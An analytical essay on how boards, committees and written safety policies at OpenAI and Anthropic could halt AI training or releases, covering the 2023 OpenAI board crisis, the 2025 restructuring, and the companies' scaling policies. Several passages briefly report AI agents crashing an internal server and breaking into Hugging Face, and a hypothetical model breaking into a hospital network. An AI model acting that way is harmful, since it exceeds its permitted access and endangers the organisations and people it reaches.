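It is less certain that a good explanation would have saved the decision. When the evidence came out under oath, Altman denied the worst of it and kept his job. Publishing the memo in 2023 would have started an argument over who said what, and many employees would have taken Altman's side. But the board did not have to persuade everyone. If a third of the staff had decided to stay, the directors would still have had a company to run and could have bargained for more.

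This explanation seems to account for more than the other two. Without a stated reason for the firing, employees had little cause to accept the risk to their jobs and shares, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board and nobody could vote them out, but they gave in. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had written on Monday that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back.

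### If the same board had ordered a halt

In a hypothetical version of early November 2023, the six directors instead receive test results showing that the next model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The three independent directors and Sutskever vote to pause its training for six months. Altman and Brockman vote against the pause, but the board does not fire them.

The directors would have had the authority to order a halt because the board governed the company that ran the computers. Investors had accepted in writing that the mission came first, so a lawsuit over lost profits would have had little chance. Directors might still have faced private legal threats, since Toner said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the November 2023 dispute.

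Learning of the danger in time would have been much harder. The directors had found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, so they could not count on seeing an alarming test result promptly, and the results might have been unreliable. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the internal safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Documenting a halt well would have required someone to do careful tests and show the directors the results, but in 2023 the board was struggling to establish even who had told what to whom.

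The directors were willing to act, at least at first, and three of them held out for at least a day after nearly all the staff had turned against them. Sutskever was the weak point because the other three needed his vote for a majority. If he had changed his mind about the pause, the board would have split three to three. Assuming that a tied motion fails, Altman could not have lifted the pause early, and the independent directors could not have extended it beyond six months.

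Whether the pause would have survived depends on which pressures returned. Loyalty to Altman would have mattered less because he would still have been there, and most employees could have worked on existing products or safeguards. He could still have fought the order by threatening to leave, and the staff might have followed him. Fan and Nguyen note that the employees who signed the 2023 letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to consider safety. A board therefore could not have assumed that they would welcome a pause.

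A halt would have put the share sale under pressure again, and a longer halt would have put it under more. Investors who were paying for years of growth could have ignored a two-week release delay. A six-month training pause might have led them to ask for a lower price. An open-ended stop would have given them a good reason to withdraw, and employees would have known to blame the board.

The board could have avoided most of its mistakes in explaining its decision by asking outside experts to repeat the tests, briefing senior researchers and Microsoft before the vote, and publishing a summary the same day. Murati and Sutskever would have found it easier to defend a test result than a judgment about Altman's character. But the directors could not have published instructions for a biological weapon to prove their point. Employees without access to the details would have had to trust the directors,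 and Altman, if he disagreed, could have called the tests inconclusive.

Microsoft's ability to hire the staff would have been the hardest pressure to remove. A paused team is an obvious target for recruiters, and Nadella's reason for wanting to keep the group together would have applied equally during a pause. In a May 2024 Economist article, summarized in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024), Toner and McCauley argued that a company's "experiment in self-governance" cannot reliably serve the public without regulation. One badly prepared firing is weak evidence for so general a claim, but it supports them on this point, because OpenAI's board could stop OpenAI from training a model, but only a government could have stopped the same researchers from training it at Microsoft.

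## OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee since 2025

The nonprofit board that backed down in November 2023 had governed all of OpenAI. In December 2024, the company proposed limiting the nonprofit to charitable work in fields such as health care and education and running the business without it. OpenAI dropped that plan under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. On October 28, 2025, it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with less to decide, but the foundation still controls the company's board and has a say over safety.

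OpenAI signed a memorandum with California, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection on largely the same terms. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the two documents contain 20 concessions, and the company's charter repeats some of the most important of them.

### Appointing and removing directors

Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's Class N shares give its board "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The word "sole" applies only to appointments. Not For Private Gain found that the charter also lets other stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

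Stockholders' power to remove directors is a limited threat to the Foundation. If the Foundation opposed a removal with its original 26% stake, the removal would need the support of about 90% of all the remaining shares. On a board of nine, stockholders could remove up to three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Still, investors angry about a halt could threaten to remove particular directors, and removal will become easier if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 15%, a removal would need about 78% of the other shares.

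The Foundation's own board decides whether ever to give up its Class N shares.

### Safety decisions and profit

Paragraph 8 says the company's charter must require its board to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's directors balance interests as directors of any other PBC do when they set prices or sign leases, but on a safety question they must ignore stockholders' losses, even if a pause would cost $50 billion.

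The rule does not require caution, however. A director who fears a less careful rival can vote to continue and truthfully say that humanity's interest is the only reason. Another might argue that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research. The rule prevents directors from treating investors' gains as a reason in themselves, but it does little to restrain a director who thinks OpenAI's success is good for humanity.

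### What the committee can stop

The SSC had less power when OpenAI announced it in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee in September 2024, when Kolter became chair. The committee's authority still comes from a written consent that the board adopted that month.

Paragraph 11 of the memorandum now lets the SSC require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, if OpenAI's tests place a new model below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards, management could release it under that policy. The committee could still halt the release without showing that anyone broke a rule.

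Because the clause mentions only releases, the company's lawyers could argue that halting a release is the most drastic measure allowed, and that a training pause goes too far. The committee's lawyers would point to its oversight of "model development" under paragraph 9, which also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. On this reading, the committee could refuse to approve the security plan for a training run, and the company could not properly proceed without an approved plan.

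The committee has the better argument, since "development" would otherwise mean very little. But its approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has not explained what that practice was. If the committee had only reviewed finished models, the company could say it had promised only that.

Internal use is harder to classify, because a model that only OpenAI's staff use may have been "deployed" even though it has not been released. On June 27, 2026, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). On July 4 the models' agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. The company should arguably have asked the SSC before resuming if the approval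 right covers internal use, but management could decide alone if it covers only releases.

The result of a tied vote could also depend on whether the company needs the committee's approval to release a model or the committee has to order a halt. If four committee members attend and split two to two, a motion to halt the release fails and the release goes ahead, whereas the same split would block the release if the company needed approval.

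The memorandum therefore clearly allows the committee to delay a release, and probably allows it to pause training. It sets no time limit on withholding approval, so the committee could do so until a safety condition is met. For anything outside the committee's authority, the Foundation has to rely on the company's directors, who can stop any work and may not consider profit when deciding whether to do so.

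### Protection against changes

OpenAI cannot easily remove these powers against the Foundation's wishes. Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other stock with the right to vote on directors (except some Class B shares) or to amend its charter in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. The rule that safety decisions consider only the mission is in the same article of the charter as the mission, so changing that rule also requires approval.

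If the Foundation is willing to give up a power, only the attorneys general can object. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. The attorney general cannot veto the change, but three weeks is enough time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and ask a court to intervene.

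The SSC has weaker protection. The Foundation must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. The company must hand over its contract with the Foundation, and any material amendments, "promptly", which could mean after they take effect.

The memorandum specifies even less about the committee's membership. The chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, and Kolter was to hold the post when the restructuring closed. The memorandum does not fix the committee's size, name its other members or protect any of them from removal. Unless the Foundation's rules prevent it, a majority of its board could replace the members who voted for a halt. The new members could then lift the halt, and the duty to notify California would not apply because the committee's authority would not have changed.

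### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum lists no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. The attorney general's promise not to oppose the restructuring also depends on OpenAI not having left out material facts. If it did, California could revive its objection, though undoing the restructuring of such a large company would be a drastic step.

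Both attorneys general can also use their ordinary authority over charities, whose directors owe their duties to the mission and the public. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could therefore intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

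It would be hard to prove that the committee had acted for commercial reasons, because its members could say they had considered the mission and judged the risk acceptable, and outsiders do not see its records. Not For Private Gain called for the attorneys general to require written reasons at the time of each major decision. The memorandum requires senior company managers to be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year, but it requires no such meetings with the SSC.

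An attorney general may also be reluctant to act. The memorandum begins by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for California's economy, and it includes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state. An elected official who sued to stop a major release would be opposing an employer the state had just worked to keep.

### Musk v. Altman and private lawsuits

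Elon Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether anyone besides an attorney general can hold the nonprofit to its mission. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI replied that a donor had no right to bring such a claim.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026. Until 1964, she explained in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed others with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, to sue as well. In 2005 another California court let a donor sue UCLA's foundation over a surgery professorship that the university had failed to fill with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers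 held that Musk could also sue as a donor, although he had given much of the money through funds that formally owned it.

Musk still had to show that he had given the money for a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. His case therefore depended largely on whether, as he said, he had given it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

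The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to sue from when he discovered the breach, or should have discovered it. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when a Microsoft investment removed the limits on investors' profits, while OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. Judge Gonzalez Rogers therefore dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Musk then announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026).

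OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one", but it dealt with Musk's delay in suing and left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The January ruling matters more for a future halt, though it is one trial judge's reading of California law and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. It helps donors who attached conditions to their gifts, and it might also help a dissenting Foundation director, since the 1964 decision covers trustees. Employees, customers and worried members of the public still depend on the attorneys general to act.

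Musk also waited 21 months for a verdict, which would be far too long in an emergency. And when a charity changes gradually, each step may seem too small to sue over until the time limit for challenging the first ones has passed.

### Two boards with mostly the same people

If the courts are slow, holding the company to its mission depends mostly on the Foundation's own directors, nearly all of whom also run the company. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make its mission and commercial success advance together. Not For Private Gain describes it as one of the arrangement's main weaknesses.

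After the restructuring, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Bank chief executives Vélez and Vince later joined both boards, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's. If nobody has left or changed boards since, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

If every director attends and a simple majority decides, pausing training takes five of the nine votes on the company's board, and replacing company directors takes six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

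| Company directors who want a pause | Vote on the company's board | Vote on the Foundation's board, if Kolter and Christiano agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of nine | 3 to 6 | 5 to 6 | Training continues |
| Four of nine | 4 to 5 | 6 to 5 | The Foundation can replace an opponent and get the pause |
| Five of nine | 5 to 4 | 7 to 4 | The company's board orders the pause itself |

The Foundation's power over the company's board therefore changes the outcome only when exactly four company directors want a pause. If fewer do, the Foundation lacks the votes, and if more do, the board can act without it.

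Each additional director who sits only on the Foundation's board would make this power more useful. The memorandum required OpenAI to have a second such director within a year, by late October 2026. Christiano appears to meet Delaware's version of the requirement. The Delaware Department of Justice described it as at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. California's version is less clear because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. If "current" means a director already in office in October 2025, Christiano does not count and one of the directors from that time had to leave the company's board. OpenAI's promise that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board fits that stricter reading. When the Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it mentioned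 its commitments to the attorneys general but did not say whether he fulfilled this one.

Under the stricter reading, if one of the nine had moved and nobody had filled the empty company seat, three Foundation-only directors would need just three of the remaining eight to join them for a majority.

The other directors also have conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The memorandum requires most company directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

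The SSC may be slightly more independent. Besides Kolter, its members after the 2024 reorganization were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, and all three later sat on both boards. If all three still serve, Kolter and Christiano are two of five members and need one more vote to halt a release.

### Staff and information

The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. At the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no duty to do itself, but his description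 leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release on safety grounds.

The Foundation could fix the staffing problem itself. Under paragraph 13, the company must provide the people and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two. The Foundation could ask for a dozen engineers to repeat the company's tests. Those engineers would still depend on the company for their careers, so some outside hires would be better. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company even signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, which is a sign of the nonprofit's dependence.

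As chair, Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever safety information the company shares with that board. His right to information is similarly limited, because it doesn't entitle him to hear about a failed test that managers haven't reported to the board. Staff who worked for the committee could look for such failures themselves.

Christiano's appointment partly addresses the criticism about expertise. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has tested advanced models for the US government. He keeps a government advisory post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and model evaluations. He knows which questions to ask about a disputed test, but one more part-time director cannot replace a staff. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that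 outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### Unpublished terms

Outsiders cannot verify much about the committee's powers. OpenAI has not published the board consent of September 2024 or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. These documents might show whether the committee can stop a training run. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one regulator should know what it covers.

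OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security" either. The term clearly covers a model that helps people build weapons. It is less clear whether it covers a contract with the Pentagon or an order for the computers to train a much larger model. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract. If managers classify such decisions as commercial, the committee may never see them. The charter rule helps somewhat because it treats the committee's own actions and decisions as safety matters, but the committee can only take up questions it knows about.

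OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report on progress toward its mission. The memorandum requires "fully public reports at least annually", which implies a first report by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The group asked OpenAI to explain how it defines safety and security, when the SSC had used its powers, what staff and money the committee had, and whether anyone had told the committee about the failures before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum doesn't require these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report mostly about useful products and charitable grants.

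Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, and much of its case rests on a lack of public evidence. The SSC, for example, may have helpers whom OpenAI has never mentioned. By the group's count, OpenAI met or presumably met 13 of 20 commitments and was potentially in breach of three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, providing the nonprofit with resources, and keeping most company directors independent. But the public, whom the Foundation exists to serve, has little means of checking. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but said "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

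### What a stock-market listing would change

Listing OpenAI on a stock exchange, which Dina reported as possible in 2027, would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares and does not depend on how much of the company others own. New investors could not get stock with a competing right to elect directors unless the Foundation agreed or the Class B exception applied. Under the charter, directors would still have to ignore stockholders' profits in safety decisions.

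Investors and their bankers might ask the Foundation to give up some of these powers before the sale. It could agree, but would first have to notify California where the memorandum requires it. The SSC's approval right may be the easiest to weaken, because it depends on a contract between two organizations with largely the same directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this contract and the Class N powers would survive a listing.

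A stock market listing would also dilute the Foundation's stake, making it easier for stockholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. If the share price fell during a halt, directors would see each day what the halt was costing. They would have to ignore that in their safety decisions, but employees who own shares would not be under the same obligation.

However, the public could learn more, because a company that sells shares must describe who controls it and file its important contracts. Anthropic had to file its trust agreement when it went public, and OpenAI might have to file the SSC's contract.

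### The committee and Anthropic's Trust

OpenAI's SSC is much better equipped than Anthropic's trustees to stop a release at short notice. Suppose each company plans to release a model on Friday, and on Wednesday its oversight body sees a test in which the model broke into a hospital's network. Three votes on a five-member SSC would be enough to require OpenAI to hold the model back. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade four directors to vote for a delay, or start replacing directors with two days left.

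The Foundation has less of an advantage over Anthropic's Trust when it comes to halting training. If the SSC's contract does not cover a training run, both bodies must act through their company's board. The Foundation chooses every OpenAI director, while the Trust chooses only a majority of Anthropic's, but most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on OpenAI's board.

| | OpenAI's SSC and Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
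|---|---|---|
| Release delay | The SSC can order it | Needs a vote of the company's board |
| Training pause | Probably within the SSC's approval right; otherwise needs the company's board | Needs a vote of the company's board |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of eleven Foundation directors, by count | None of the four trustees |
| Who could undo its decision | A majority of the Foundation's board, by replacing SSC members | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
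| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general | Stockholders with 10% of the relevant votes for a year |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent in another way, because neither they nor the Trust has money in the company. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, had a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a halt cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed and might bias the SSC's judgment about releases.

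The mission-only rule forbids SSC members from protecting the stake for its own sake. But a member could sincerely believe that $20 billion for curing diseases would do humanity more good than delaying a model that might be safe. Anthropic's trustees have no such fund to protect, but they cannot hold a model back themselves.

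## Company safety policies that call for a halt

A board or committee can defend a halt more easily if the company has already written down what should cause one. OpenAI's directors had no such rule in November 2023 and struggled to explain themselves. Both companies now have written safety policies. Anthropic's policy used to contain a plain promise to pause, but the company has since made that promise depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's policy still contains a rule for stopping development, which management applies and can rewrite.

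### Anthropic's promise and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. No company had published a policy of this kind before, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level.

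If tests had shown that the next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic's 2023 promise would have required it to wait until its defenses against theft were good enough for such a model, even if OpenAI carried on.

The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the company's stated commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version left some room for temporary fixes. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

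Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

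- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.
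- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. A worried director could have cited the 2023 promise as a rule, but under the present wording would mostly have to argue for a pause without one.

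### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterwards, they send the report and their decisions to the board and the Trust.

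Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. For example, managers might conclude that a model could help criminals attack power grids, but that withholding it would make the world little safer because rivals sell models almost as dangerous.

This is the closest the trustees come to having their own veto. They only have to withhold approval, whereas starting a halt through the board requires four directors to vote for it. If the four trustees decide by majority, two of them could block approval. The board's own approval would also fail on a three-to-three tie, unless the chief executive can still break ties.

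But managers can avoid the vote by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, so they would probably decide whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. Anthropic's August 2026 report found catastrophic risk from automated research to be low, so that finding presumably did not depend on the comparison.

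A model could also be on sale for months before the trustees vote on the report that justifies it, because risk reports cover models already in use on a given date and do not accompany each release. The policy does not specify what happens if the trustees refuse to approve a report. Sharma wanted investors to ask who ensures that approvals come before release, and how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust.

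The trustees can at least check what managers tell them. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic must get their approval for its choice of reviewers and brief them regularly. Employees have a channel for reporting breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and at least 200 of them see each risk report unredacted. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the people who can receive it must be a director.

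The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. So the board could abolish the trustees' approval right even if the trustees objected, though on a full board the four directors elected by the trustees could vote the change down. The company has revised the policy four times since the February rewrite. Most of the changes were small, but the April 29 revision gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews.

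### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On November 10, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research. This is the most demanding threshold in the policy and is meant to mark the point at which AI starts to dramatically speed up its own development.

Anthropic can meet the policy's condition in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that growth into one, for an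 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the finding concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

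Forecasts make sense here because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards, and it may have been late this time too. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

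The policy did not require Anthropic to halt anything at that point. It called for:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats from staff or from the models themselves
- systematic tests of Claude's behavior and tendencies
- an in-house team better at getting past Claude's safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to try
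- risk reports on all of this, with outside review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached its goal for in-house testing on October 6, nearly three months early.

The industry recommendations at this threshold are much harder to meet. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that its chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic treats meeting these recommendations as a goal, not a condition for continuing.

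Anthropic's promises to delay probably did not apply either. It would have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, but Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry". Anthropic also could not easily have shown that all its competitors had strong safety cases, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face less than four months earlier.

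Anthropic wrote only that "we" had made the determination. Under the policy, neither the board nor the Trust has to approve such a finding, so Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have made it themselves. The board presumably knew, because American law requires a majority of directors to sign a registration statement, but signing a disclosure to investors is different from deciding whether research should continue.

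Even Anthropic's duty to bring in outside reviewers may not apply yet. It applies when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model does. The next risk report, due by about February 2027, should show whether the company still considers the risk low. If the company relies instead on the comparison with rivals, the trustees will get to vote.

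### OpenAI's rule for critical capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has a stricter rule. Once OpenAI judges that a model has reached "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research, the company is supposed to stop developing that model. The rule covers training as well as release, and the framework also applies to models that only OpenAI's staff use.

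The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises Altman on risks, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, but Altman or his delegate makes the final decision. The SSC can order OpenAI to hold back a release, even one Altman has approved.

The framework does not list the safeguards that a model at the critical level would need, though OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI then classified Astra as critical-level for hacking without having updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain, which described the protections as "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI did pause some work that summer, and in August it promised to revise the framework. But if a company chooses the safeguards while a model is on hold, the people who want to resume strongly influence what counts as sufficient.

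OpenAI changes the framework through the same steps it uses to apply it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The SSC could reasonably claim that its approval right covers such a change, since few company actions have more to do with safety. Only the contract behind that right could settle the question, and it is unpublished. The framework's April 2025 text still does not describe the company's present structure or the SSC's power to halt a release.

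OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to announcing any such change publicly and to checking that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, describes a different kind of halt. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

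This stop-and-assist promise is triggered by a rival's success rather than a dangerous test result. Keeping it would take OpenAI out of the race, but OpenAI would first have to admit that it was losing and that the rival deserved its trust. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, so dropping the promise might breach those agreements. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether it is still committed to the promise and how it would carry it out.

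OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment fits well with Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead. If Anthropic were far ahead, it would have to slow down until it could show that its model was safe, and OpenAI would have to help instead of overtaking it. But each company would be judging the other, with no independent arbiter.

### What California can enforce

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little besides embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company may change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

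The law does not require a framework to include a rule for halting work, which gave companies a reason to write narrow frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and Europe's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found that the new document omits the duty to stop at critical capability. It also omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and largely covers models used outside the company. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside views on its tests, whereas the older one commits it to working with third parties.

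So OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the weaker document, but its rule for stopping development appears only in the voluntary one. Anthropic also separates the two, writing in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles laws such as SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks".

Even if a stop rule were enforceable, the fine for breaking it would be small. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general, and the internal documents that might come out, would harm the company more than the fine.

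| Policy | What triggers a stop | Who decides | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, on their proposal, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, by the same process |
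| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No stop at critical capability | None needed | OpenAI, which must publish and explain material changes |
| OpenAI Charter | A careful rival close to building AGI | Not specified | OpenAI, within its agreements with the attorneys general |

### Pacing the Frontier

Since the summer of 2026, the companies have talked less about pausing alone and more about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (Lawfare). These developers would have to include well-funded companies in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

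On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Some wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

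In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some forms of cooperation between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, whatever their motives. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so it would slow development but would not be any of the three kinds of halt.

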